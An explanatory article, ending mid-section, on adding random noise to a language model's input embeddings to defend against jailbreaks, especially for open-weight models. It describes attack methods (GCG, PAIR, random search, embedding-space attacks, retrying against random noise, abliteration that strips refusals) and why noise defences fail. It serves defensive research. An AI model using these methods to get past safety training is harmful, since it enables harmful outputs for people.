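# Adding noise to a language model's input embeddings as a defence when the weights are open

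## Prompts, embeddings and who controls inference

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is one trained further so that its continuations read as answers. Some developers, including Meta, Google and Moonshot AI, publish open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings that get round the training. Embedding noise is a proposed countermeasure in which whoever runs the model changes the lists of numbers that represent the user's prompt, usually at random, before the model processes them. This is meant to disrupt finely tuned attacks while still letting the model answer ordinary questions.

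The defence adds noise to the input embeddings at one step of the computation, and whoever controls the machine running the model can skip that step. So it helps to know first how a prompt enters the model.

### From text to tokens to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The model holds a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a list of d numbers called the token's embedding. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a d of 4,096, so a ten-token prompt enters the model as 40,960 numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings along with everything else in the model. Tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar embeddings, which is some reason to expect that a token's meaning will survive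 a small change to its embedding.

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) give a compact notation for this in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. X is the vocabulary, and E is the table lookup that sends each token to a point in d-dimensional space. A prompt of n tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), becomes the sequence e = (E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)). The rest of the model is a function f that takes a sequence of vectors of any length and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means that the token is more likely to come next. Under the simplest rule, greedy selection, the program picks the token with the highest score, appends its embedding to e, and runs f again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. An answer of 150 tokens takes 150 rounds, and every round depends on the prompt and the answer so far.

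The operator (the party that runs the model and decides what code runs between it and the user) adds embedding noise between the lookup and f. It replaces each eᵢ with eᵢ + zᵢ, where zᵢ is a list of d numbers. In the simplest version, each number is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Almost none of the noisy vectors match a row of the table, but f can still process them because it accepts any vectors.

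Besides the user's words, a chat model's input usually contains a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and a template of markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. Hase and colleagues add noise only to the user's part, reasoning that an attacker cannot change the rest. They also add no noise to the tokens of the model's own answer.

Other techniques in model safety also use noise but have little to do with this one. Some methods for removing knowledge from a model use noise during training, which changes the weights. Privacy researchers add noise, typically to training updates or published results, to limit what anyone can learn about one person's data. Other researchers add noise to a model's weights, which affects how the model handles every input, whereas embedding noise affects one prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

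### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A language model produces a refusal one token at a time, like any other answer. Safety training makes an apology the most likely continuation of an undisguised harmful request. Hase and colleagues observe that a reply that opens by declining usually goes on to explain why, and one that opens by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The first few tokens therefore largely determine whether the model refuses, and a modest shift in their scores can change the rest of the reply. Attackers look for inputs that produce such a shift, and defenders add noise to the input to try to undo it.

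A jailbreak prompt is a prompt that someone has built to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Three kinds recur in the research on noise:

- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated search that uses the model's internal values to find a string of tokens to add to the request. The string tends to look like gibberish, and a filter that measures how improbable a text is will often catch it.
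- Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) has a second language model rewrite the request, in the manner of a con artist, into fluent text that stays close to the original meaning.
- Random search (RS) combines a handwritten template with trial and error.

How often a model refuses direct harmful requests is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a stress test by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that Moonshot's current open-weight model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but that an attacker could get it to comply with nearly all of them.

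Researchers sum up such tests in an attack success rate, or ASR. They run N attack prompts through the model, show each answer to a judge, and compute

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N,

where Jᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the i-th answer harmful and 0 if not. The judge is usually another language model, since reading every answer by hand is slow. Hase and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model, and took their attack prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Against Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model that academics built on Meta's Llama, they had 100 GCG prompts, 82 PAIR prompts and 100 RS prompts. With no defence in place the success rates were 94%, 84.1% and 96%.

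Those rates are so high partly because the prompts are ready-made attacks found by earlier searches, so they don't estimate how often Vicuna misbehaves in ordinary use. The team tested only the RS prompts against Llama-2-7B, because the collection's GCG and PAIR prompts for that model had reported success rates of 3% and 0%. An ASR depends on the prompt set, the model and the judge, and means little unless all three are specified. The samples are also small. With 100 prompts and a true rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two defences may well be due to chance.

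ASR has another weakness that matters for this defence. A judge that looks for harmful content will pass incoherent text as well as a refusal. Enough noise makes any prompt unintelligible, so a model can get an ASR near zero by answering incoherently, without refusing anything. Hase and colleagues also cut answers off at 150 tokens, so a model that began with a refusal and complied later could count as safe. The problem of incoherence, at least, can be checked by measuring benign performance, or how well the defended model does on ordinary requests. Hase and colleagues used two public tests for this. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and uses a language model to compare the answers with reference answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check by rule.

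### Knowing the weights and running the model

An attacker has white-box access when they know a model's weights and can see its internal values. Everyone has this access to an open-weight model. Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Control of inference is separate from white-box access, and whoever has it decides what happens to a prompt on the way in and to an answer on the way out.

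CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, defines a closed model as one that people reach only through its developer's own interface. The developer knows the weights and runs inference, while everyone else sends text and gets text back. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them and run inference themselves. An operator adds embedding noise during inference, so the published weights don't contain it. How well the noise works as a defence therefore depends on what access the attacker has, and there are three cases.

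### Case A: the operator hosts the model and accepts only text

Suppose a company downloads Llama, runs it on its own servers and gives its customers a chat window. The tokenizer, the embedding table, the noise and f all run on the company's machines. Customers send text, and they can't bypass the noise on any prompt.

A customer who wants to attack the model may have a copy of the same weights to test prompts on. This is an advantage over attacking a closed model, where the attacker often has to develop a prompt on a different model and hope that it transfers. If the defence is public, the attacker can also test prompts against it, using the same noise scale. The defence therefore has to rely on the attacker being unable to predict the particular noise that the server will draw when the prompt arrives, since very little else is secret in this setting.

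Randomness also helps the attacker, who can resend a failed prompt and get a fresh draw of noise. If a prompt succeeds on a share p of independent draws, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 20, this is about 64%. An operator can limit how many requests a user makes, or run the model on several noisy copies of each prompt and take a vote, so that one lucky draw doesn't decide the result. A defence that uses a single noisy copy and lets through 5% of attacks when each prompt is tried once may be much weaker against an attacker who keeps retrying.

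Open weights help the operator as well as the attacker. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add noise to the input embeddings with a few lines of code, without retraining the model. A company that uses a closed model through its developer's API can't access the embeddings, so only the developer could add noise to them.

Such a company also takes on work that the developer of a closed model would do for its customers. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance on this, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes as a taxonomy of risks and evaluations to measure them. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, and the taxonomy has since become part of a public test suite, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and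 Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the two companies advise organisations to keep several layers of control that they can update quickly, because retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. The examples are input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limiting and human oversight. Embedding noise isn't on that list, but it would fit because an operator can switch it on or retune it in an afternoon. Hase and colleagues expect defences like theirs to work as one layer among several.

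The guidance also warns, according to Help Net Security's summary, that fine-tuning a model (training it further), merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact. An operator who downloads a repackaged copy may therefore get a model that works well but no longer refuses harmful requests. Embedding noise can't restore those refusals, because at best it disrupts an attack so that the model refuses as it was trained to. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published. Operators who plan to rely on embedding noise need to make that check first.

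### Case B: the operator also accepts embeddings

Some customers have reasons to skip the tokenizer. They may have trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors that steers the model towards a task but doesn't correspond to any words. Or they may convert images or other data into vectors themselves. An operator can serve these customers by letting them submit embeddings directly.

An attacker limited to text on Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens to choose from at each position, and each token maps to a fixed row of the embedding table. An attacker who can supply embeddings directly can use any point in a 4,096-dimensional space and move through it in steps as small as they like. Searching over text is slower and clumsier because the search has to jump from token to token.

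Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that embedding-space attacks on open models got round safety training and triggered harmful behaviour more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning changes the model itself. Across several datasets and models, they also used embedding-space attacks to recover some of the knowledge that researchers had supposedly deleted.

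Schwinn and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model, so strictly their finding applies to attackers who run the model themselves. It extends to any hosted service that accepts embeddings and runs the same weights, because an attacker can find a damaging sequence of embeddings on a private copy and submit it to the service.

The operator still adds noise in this case, and the attacker still can't switch it off. But the attacker can search for vectors that keep working under most draws of the noise, and these vectors don't have to correspond to any text. Hase and colleagues tested only text attacks, so their results don't show how well noise defends against such vectors. Proofs about noise apply most naturally here, because a certificate (a proof that a decision stays the same for every change up to a stated size) measures change as distance between vectors. However, an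 attacker who submits their own vectors has no reason to stay within the stated size.

One simple response is for the operator to reject vectors that lie unusually far from any real token. Another is to replace each submitted vector with the nearest row of the embedding table, but this in effect restores a text-only service and ruins the soft prompts that customers wanted to send. If no customers want to send soft prompts, the operator can leave vector input turned off.

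### Case C: the attacker runs the model

When the weights are open, the attacker controls inference. They can download the model, run it with their own code and leave the noise out. Even an attacker who started from a defended version would have little to change. Hase and colleagues point out that their procedure reduces to ordinary, undefended generation if the number of protected output tokens is set to zero and the lines that add noise are skipped.

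The attacker also won't need jailbreak prompts for long. A technique called abliteration changes a downloaded model so that it stops refusing, and free software now automates it. In 2026, Financial Times reporters used one such tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had refused. Their story also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's creator told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, that these had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it runs safety evaluations before each launch.

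The ten minutes are the reporters' own experience. The larger numbers are a developer's claims about the success of his own software, and a download count doesn't measure the number of people. As a rough cross-check, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search phrase "abliterated". That search covers the output of every tool and presumably includes several copies of the same model in different sizes and formats. Even if both figures are ten times too high, someone who wants a model without refusals can find one ready-made without running the tool.

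Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is about right for people who run their own copy, because nobody can enforce safeguards on them. It goes too far for open-weight models in general, because a company that hosts a model can still enforce safeguards on its customers, who can't abliterate the copy on its servers. Microsoft and NVIDIA, quoted by Help Net Security, are more careful, saying that once organisations hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

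*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, notes that a developer cannot recall weights after release. A patch to a hosted service reaches every user at once, but a safer version of a published model reaches only those who choose to download it. People who removed the defence from the old version are unlikely to do so.

Some developers have responded by filtering the training data, which changes the weights themselves. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its open GPT-OSS models, as The Irish Times notes, and Moonshot did something similar with cyber-related data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reported that the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, though The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* cautions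 that nobody had independently verified the figures. That is a modest reduction, and the model still did better than its predecessor. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, doubted in the Financial Times story that leaving out harmful data makes a model well behaved, and suggested that it could make a model worse at noticing malicious use. Still, an attacker who downloads a model trained on filtered data would have to teach it what it never learned. Embedding noise gives no such protection because it leaves the weights unchanged, so the attacker gets the same file whether or not anyone else runs the model with noise.

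## The kinds of embedding noise and how large each one is

The simplest embedding noise changes every coordinate of an embedding independently. Hase and colleagues compared it with three other kinds because they suspected that a token's meaning lies mainly in its embedding's direction rather than its length. If they were right, noise that changes only the length should do less damage to ordinary prompts. The four kinds use the noise parameter σ so differently that a σ of 1 is workable for one kind but would make the noise much larger than the embedding for another.

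### Four random kinds

For an embedding e, write ‖e‖ for its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and u = e/‖e‖ for the vector of length 1 that points the same way. As before, z is the list of d random draws with standard deviation σ, and z₁ is the first of them. The operator replaces e with one of the following:

- Isotropic Gaussian noise gives e + z, which moves the embedding in a completely random direction.
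- Hard directional noise gives e + z₁u. It uses a single random number, which lengthens or shortens the embedding along its own line.
- Soft directional noise gives e + z ⊙ u, where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. This amounts to multiplying the i-th coordinate of e by its own random factor, 1 + zᵢ/‖e‖.
- Orthogonal noise gives e + z − (z·u)u. It starts from isotropic noise and subtracts the part that lies along e, so the movement is entirely sideways.

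Each token in the user's part of the prompt gets its own independent draw of noise. The rest of the input, which an attacker can't change in a plain chat window, gets none. Hase and colleagues took this scheme from earlier defences such as SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in the user's text. The scheme also usefully leaves the system prompt intact. In their Llama-2-7B tests, that prompt told the model to avoid harmful and unethical content. If an application pastes web pages or uploaded files into another part of the input, an attacker may have written those, and the operator would need to add noise there too.

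*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes adding isotropic noise to the embeddings of a question and of the model's finished answer, then measuring how much the probability of each answer token varies. The method uses the noisy embeddings only to score an existing answer, so the model doesn't have to generate a good new answer from them.

### Converting σ into distance

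We can compare the kinds of noise by how far each one moves a token. For isotropic noise, the squared distance is z₁² + … + z_d². Each term averages σ², so the sum averages dσ². The square root of that average is the root-mean-square (RMS) distance, σ√d. Orthogonal noise moves the token in only d−1 dimensions, so its RMS distance is σ√(d−1). Hard directional noise moves the token by |z₁|, so its RMS distance is σ. For soft directional noise, the squared distance is z₁²u₁² + … + z_d²u_d². The squares of u's coordinates add up to 1, so this averages σ² and the RMS distance is again σ.

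For Vicuna-13B, d is 5,120 and √d is about 71.6. The table converts the ranges of σ over which Hase and colleagues saw the noise go from having little effect on GCG prompts to stopping nearly all of them.

| Kind of noise | RMS distance | Range of σ on Vicuna-13B | Distance moved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | σ√d | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Orthogonal | σ√(d−1) | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
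| Soft directional | σ | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Hard directional | σ | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

The values of σ differ by a factor of 20 to more than 60, mostly because of the √d. Measured by how far the noise moves an embedding, isotropic, orthogonal and soft directional noise all work over about the same range, and hard directional noise works at less than half that distance.

Even the people who choose σ can misjudge the size of the noise if they look only at σ. Hase and colleagues used orthogonal noise with σ = 0.05 against the random-search (RS) attack on Llama-2-7B, and described the attack as easy to disrupt with very little perturbation. But with d = 4,096, that σ moves each token's embedding by 3.2, which is further than anything in the Vicuna ranges above.

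Two kinds of noise with the same RMS distance can also behave differently. With isotropic noise, the distance each token moves combines thousands of independent draws, so it hardly varies. On Vicuna-13B, its standard deviation is about 1% of its average. With hard directional noise, the distance depends on one draw per token. Half of all tokens move by less than 0.67σ and about one in twenty moves by more than 2σ, so some tokens in a single prompt will barely move while others move much further.

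These distances are all per token. If the user's part has n tokens and each gets independent noise, the RMS distance for the whole part is √n times larger. At an isotropic σ of 0.04, a 100-token prompt on Vicuna-13B moves by about 29 in total. Anyone comparing two papers needs to check which distance each one uses.

### How long an embedding is

Whether 0.7 is a small move depends on the embeddings' original length. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports average lengths of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.09 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.38 for Qwen3-8B, and 1.08 for the text embeddings of LLaVA-v1.5, an image-reading model built on Vicuna.

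That last figure is the closest available to Vicuna-13B, but not an exact match. LLaVA-v1.5 comes in two sizes, and Li and colleagues don't say in their table which one they measured. The 7B version uses Vicuna-v1.5-7B, with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). Still, every text average that Li and colleagues list is between 0.8 and 1.4, so a length of about 1 is a reasonable guess for Vicuna-13B. The calculations below use 1.08.

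By that figure, the isotropic noise in the table is large, ranging from two-thirds of an embedding's length to more than two and a half times that length. Nearly all of it is perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 34 degrees at the low end and 69 degrees at the high end.

The noise is less destructive than it sounds, because it is spread over 5,120 dimensions and moves the embedding only a little in any one of them. Two tokens whose embeddings are at right angles are about 1.5 apart. For the noisy version of one to end up nearer to the other, the noise has to move it more than half that distance, or 0.76, along the line between them. Isotropic noise with σ = 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.04 along any fixed line, so this would take a draw 19 standard deviations out. Even two tokens only 0.5 apart would need a draw more than six standard deviations out. In principle,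 you can therefore nearly always recover the original token by finding the closest row of the embedding table. This shows only that the information is still there, because the model doesn't do that lookup and the noise passes through all its later computation along with the token.

Embedding lengths also matter to operators who accept images. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-v1.5's image vectors averaged about 40 in length when they entered the language model, with a very wide spread. Noise that moves a text token by almost three times its length would move a typical image vector by less than a tenth of its length. An operator who tunes σ on text and uses the same value for images would leave most image input nearly unprotected.

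### Do the directional kinds preserve direction?

Hase and colleagues designed the two directional kinds of noise because they worried that large isotropic noise might disrupt an embedding's direction and so destroy its meaning. Soft directional noise doesn't avoid this problem, and hard directional noise avoids it only part of the time. The derivation below shows this from the noise formulas and the architecture of Llama-type models, but no one has reported measuring it.

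Soft directional noise multiplies each coordinate by its own random factor, which changes the proportions between coordinates. The part of the noise along e is z₁u₁² + … + z_d u_d². Unless a few coordinates dominate the embedding, these thousands of small random terms mostly cancel, and more than 99% of the squared movement is perpendicular to e. A soft σ of 0.5 turns the embedding by about 25 degrees and a σ of 2.5 by about 67 degrees, roughly as much as isotropic noise that moves it the same distance. That would explain why the two ranges in the table are so close. Soft noise differs from isotropic noise mainly in that it tends to change the embedding's largest coordinates most.

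Hard directional noise keeps the embedding on its own line but can reverse its direction. The new vector is (‖e‖ + z₁)u, so the embedding reverses whenever z₁ is below −‖e‖. For an embedding of length 1.08, the probability of this is about one in 30 million at σ = 0.2 and one in 290 at σ = 0.4. It rises to 9% at σ = 0.8, 14% at σ = 1.0 and 18% at σ = 1.2. In a 20-token prompt at σ = 1.0, the noise would reverse nearly three tokens on average, and about 95% of noisy copies would contain at least one reversed token.

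To see what a change of length does without a reversal, follow the embedding into the first layer. Llama-type models normalise a vector before each main computation. Li and colleagues give the formula for the usual method, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε) ⊙ g,

where g is a list of learned multipliers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If an operator multiplies x by a positive number c, then c appears in both the numerator and the denominator and, apart from ε, cancels. The first attention step, where the model combines information across tokens, therefore receives almost exactly the same input as it would without the noise.

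The cancellation fails for embeddings close to zero. For an embedding of length 1.08 with d = 5,120, ‖x‖²/d is about 0.00023. ε is commonly set to 0.00001, which is only 4% of that. But if the noise shrinks the embedding to a fifth of its length, ε becomes the larger term, and the normalised vector is about 30% too short.

The embedding's length before normalisation still affects later computations, because the model adds each computation's result to a running total, called the residual stream, that starts as the unnormalised embedding e. If A is the update from the first attention step, the stream holds e + A without noise and ce + A with it. The next computation normalises that sum, so c changes the balance between the original token and the information attention adds from its context.

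Li and colleagues derived the size of this effect for image vectors, assuming for simplicity that every update in a layer has the same length. A longer vector turns less. For example, if the update A has length 0.5 and is at right angles to the token's vector e, then e turns by 25 degrees if its length is 1.08, by 43 degrees if it is half as long, and by 13 degrees if it is twice as long. Multiplying the vector by a positive number therefore keeps its initial direction but can still affect the answer, because it changes how quickly context turns the vector.

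Some defences rescale embeddings without any randomness. Token Highlighter, which *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) credits to Hu and colleagues, ranks prompt tokens by how strongly a small change in each embedding would affect the probability that the model opens with an agreeable phrase. It then shrinks the embeddings of the most influential tokens. In a comparison of defences, *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports shrink factors of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The final value of 0.5 was chosen to match another method's attack success rate, so it doesn't show that halving works best. Halving is the same change that hard directional noise makes when z₁ equals −‖e‖/2. By the argument above, it barely changes the first attention step and has to act through the residual stream.

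Reversing an embedding's sign is much more drastic. RMSNorm maps −e to the exact negative of its output for e, so in the first layer of a Llama-type model, the reversed token's attention scores with all unreversed tokens change sign. The token then draws least on the unreversed tokens it would have drawn on most.

Hard directional noise, which is purely lengthwise, moves tokens less than half as far as sideways noise does for the same effect on an attack. If direction carried the meaning and length mattered little, it should have to move them further. Reversals may explain much of the difference, since they are practically impossible at the start of the hard range but affect nearly a fifth of the tokens by its end. Ordinary rescaling also grows over that range, however, and could contribute. Redrawing any value of z₁ below −‖e‖ would separate the two explanations, but Hase and colleagues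 didn't test this.

Their orthogonal noise doesn't help settle the question either. It is isotropic noise with the part along the embedding removed, and in 5,120 dimensions that part is only about 0.02% of the squared distance. The two kinds should therefore behave almost identically, which is consistent with their matching ranges in the table.

### Choosing the perturbation

Random noise spreads its movement over every direction, so someone who can compute which direction matters needs far less movement. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes training models to refuse even when an attacker shifts the prompt's embeddings in the most harmful direction that ten steps of search can find. For Llama-2-7B, the limit on each token's shift was 5% of the average embedding length, or roughly 0.05. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training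 for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also defines the limit as a maximum distance for each token.

Distance alone can't rank a random perturbation against a chosen one. At the weakest setting in the table, isotropic noise moves a token about 13 times as far as a chosen shift of 0.05, but it typically moves the token by only 0.01 in any one chosen direction, a fifth as far as the chosen shift. Shifts of 0.05 are evidently large enough to matter, since training against them cut GCG's success on Llama-2-7B from 42.5% to 5%, though on only 40 requests.

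A defender can also choose the perturbation. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, searched for a change to each prompt that would make the model refuse it. In the simplest version, they changed one randomly chosen dimension of one token's embedding, often the last token in the prompt. They found that no dimension worked better than any other and that changing 5, 10 or 20 at once gave no extra benefit.

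Lin and colleagues write the strength of the change as ‖δ‖², a squared length, but they vary it from −30 to +30, and a squared length can't be negative. The most natural reading is that the number is the amount added to the coordinate, which would make the largest changes about 28 times the length of a typical embedding. If it is instead a signed squared distance, the largest change is √30, or about 5.5. On either reading, Lin and colleagues move one token much further than Hase and colleagues usually do, but leave most of the prompt unchanged.

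The normalisation argument suggests that adding 25 to one coordinate of a vector of length 1.08 makes that coordinate dominate, leaving the rest of the embedding at about 4% of its former size after RMSNorm. The token's original content nearly disappears from the input to the first layer, which would fit the finding that the choice of dimension made no difference. But erasing the token may not be all that matters, because then every change above a certain strength should work. When Lin and colleagues stepped through the whole range in increments of 0.05, settings that produced a refusal alternated with settings that had no visible effect, until the answers turned to gibberish, mostly at strengths above 20.

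### Text, embeddings or hidden layers

An operator could also perturb the prompt's text before tokenization, or its hidden states several layers into the model. SmoothLLM changes a set percentage of the prompt's characters by swapping individual characters, inserting new ones or overwriting a continuous stretch. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG string by insertion or overwriting stopped nearly all of those attacks.

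Text noise has the big practical advantage of also working on closed models, but its strength is hard to control. The smallest possible change is one character, and the effect of a change depends little on how many characters it involves. Lin and colleagues point out that deleting "not" changes a sentence far more than deleting "a" does.

A single typo can make the tokenizer split a familiar word into several unfamiliar fragments. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of GPT-2, found that character changes and typos altered the model's internal representations more than the other changes it covered, such as shuffling. It cautions that these edits can change how the text splits into tokens, so token positions in the original and edited text may no longer correspond. Embedding noise avoids this problem because it doesn't change the number or order of the tokens.

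Hase and colleagues tested whether the embeddings themselves mattered by replacing the embedding noise in their defence with character noise of 2% to 12% and changing nothing else. Character noise generally gave a worse balance between stopping attacks and answering ordinary requests. This supports adding noise to the embeddings, at least for the two models and three attacks they used.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, noise did worst when added to the hidden layers, which compute the values between the model's input and output. Only very strong noise had any effect there, it seldom produced a refusal, and it worked less often the deeper it was added. They suggest that this is because noise added early has more layers in which to build up.

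Differences of scale may account for part of this. Li and colleagues explain that vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them and nothing shortens the total, so the same amount of noise is a smaller fraction of the vector in later layers. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports vector lengths at the very end of the model of around 140 for Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 for Qwen2.5-7B, apparently after the final normalisation. Qwen2.5-7B's input embeddings have an average length of 0.80. A fair test of hidden-layer noise would set its strength as a fraction of the typical vector length at each layer. Until someone runs one, the practical reasons to use the embedding layer are that the operator can add noise there without modifying the model's layers, and can set its strength more finely than with noise added to the text.

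## Why noise might turn a jailbreak into a refusal, and when it does the opposite

Someone who attacks a model with GCG or PAIR usually goes through many failed prompts before one works. Lin and colleagues base their case for noise on this. If success takes that much searching, they argue, successful prompts must be thinly scattered among far more numerous prompts that the model refuses, and a small push should turn a success back into a failure. Their argument has four steps:

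1. Successful jailbreak prompts occupy small, isolated regions in the space of possible prompts.
2. Noise moves a prompt out of its region.
3. Outside the region, the model refuses.
4. The same noise doesn't make the model refuse ordinary prompts.

### Are successful prompts rare and isolated?

A successful prompt may take many rounds of searching to reach from one starting point with one method, even if such prompts aren't rare overall. "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" introduced the PAIR attack in 2023, and prompts that a search can find in twenty tries aren't very rare. A good handwritten template also works for most requests. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the template-based RS attack succeeded 85% to 90% of the time against undefended Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

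A better reason to expect jailbreaks to be fragile is that these attacks refine a refused request until the model accepts it, then stop. The final prompt often only barely avoids a refusal, so a little noise may be enough to make the model refuse again. But this depends on how people currently run attacks, and an attacker who kept searching after the first success might find a more robust prompt.

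How much noise can help also depends on the shape of the region where the model complies. Suppose that the boundary is flat. Write the user's part of the prompt as one long vector e, and let the model comply whenever a score w·e + b is above zero, where w and b are fixed. Isotropic noise changes the score by w·z, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the prompt's score is m, the noise turns compliance into refusal with probability

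P = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For any positive m, this is less than 50%, however strong the noise. A single noisy copy would stop fewer than half of such attacks, and a vote over many copies would usually bring back the harmful answer.

Now suppose instead that the model complies only inside a small ball of radius r. If the vector has N coordinates, isotropic noise nearly always moves it by close to σ√N. Once that distance exceeds 2r, almost every noisy copy lands outside the ball, and the model refuses those copies if it refuses everywhere outside the ball.

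Noise can therefore work as a reliable defence only if the region of compliance is narrow in many directions. Hase and colleagues combined several noisy copies of the input embeddings and stopped nearly all GCG prompts at their higher noise settings. This fits a ball-shaped region better than one with a flat boundary, but it isn't proof, because an incoherent answer also counts as a stopped attack.

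### What the noise-strength scans found

Lin and colleagues tested fragility more directly, using successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, RS, I-FSJ (which fills the prompt with worked examples of compliance) and AutoDAN-Turbo (which builds a library of strategies). Each scan covered 1,201 settings from −30 to +30 for one prompt and took about an hour on one graphics card. They classified each answer as a refusal, as gibberish, or as showing little or no change.

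Every jailbreak prompt, whichever attack it came from, had some setting that produced a refusal. This supports the idea that refusals lie close to successful jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues had predicted no effect below a noise strength of about 10, refusals from 10 to 20, and gibberish above that. Gibberish appeared roughly where they expected, but the other two outcomes alternated.

This fits poorly with the idea that compliance occurs in small, isolated regions. A straight line that starts inside a ball leaves it only once. Here the prompt moved in a straight line, left the region of compliance, and entered another one further along, often several times. Regions of compliance and refusal therefore seem to be interspersed around a successful prompt. Some of the alternation could also be chance, if the model was picking its tokens at random. Running each noise strength several times would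 show how much.

Because of this patchwork of refusals and compliance, an operator can't choose a noise strength that is safe for every prompt. Slightly more noise can undo a refusal that weaker noise produced.

The scans also show only that some change to the embedding makes the model refuse, whereas an operator who draws noise once needs most changes to do so. Lin and colleagues' figures leave it unclear what share of changes work. They collected about 1,000 successful changes from scans of 30 prompts, or roughly 33 per prompt. If they kept every success, only about 3% of the changes they tried worked. But they report that refusals predominate in the scans they plotted, so they may have kept only a sample of the successes. At 3%, a single random draw would rarely work, but an operator who tried 50 independent draws would find at least one refusal 78% of the time. This is why their own detector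 searches for a suitable change to each prompt.

Changing the last token worked better than changing the three words a language model had picked as most harmful, or words that set up a fictional story. Changing random tokens worked about as well as changing the harmful words. Lin and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak's success doesn't depend on a few keywords, and that the last token matters because it sums up everything before it.

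They ran the same scans on ordinary prompts and report that no noise strength produced a refusal. In later tests, the finished detector wrongly flagged 1% of AlpacaEval prompts on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, and 2% of IFEval prompts on Llama-2-7B. These low rates still support the claim that ordinary prompts rarely turn into refusals. Neither test focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, where false refusals seem most likely.

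In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations (the values it computes between input and output) over harmful requests and over harmless ones. Adding the difference between these averages to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Random noise moves a prompt only slightly in any one chosen direction, which probably explains why it leaves ordinary prompts alone. It also means that noise must stop jailbreaks by breaking something the attack depends on, rather than by pushing them towards refusal, and the model must then refuse what is left.

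### Noise that breaks refusals

In the simplest case, noise disables the jailbreak, such as the added string in a GCG prompt, and leaves a plain harmful request with noise on it. The outcome then depends on whether the model still refuses the noisy request.

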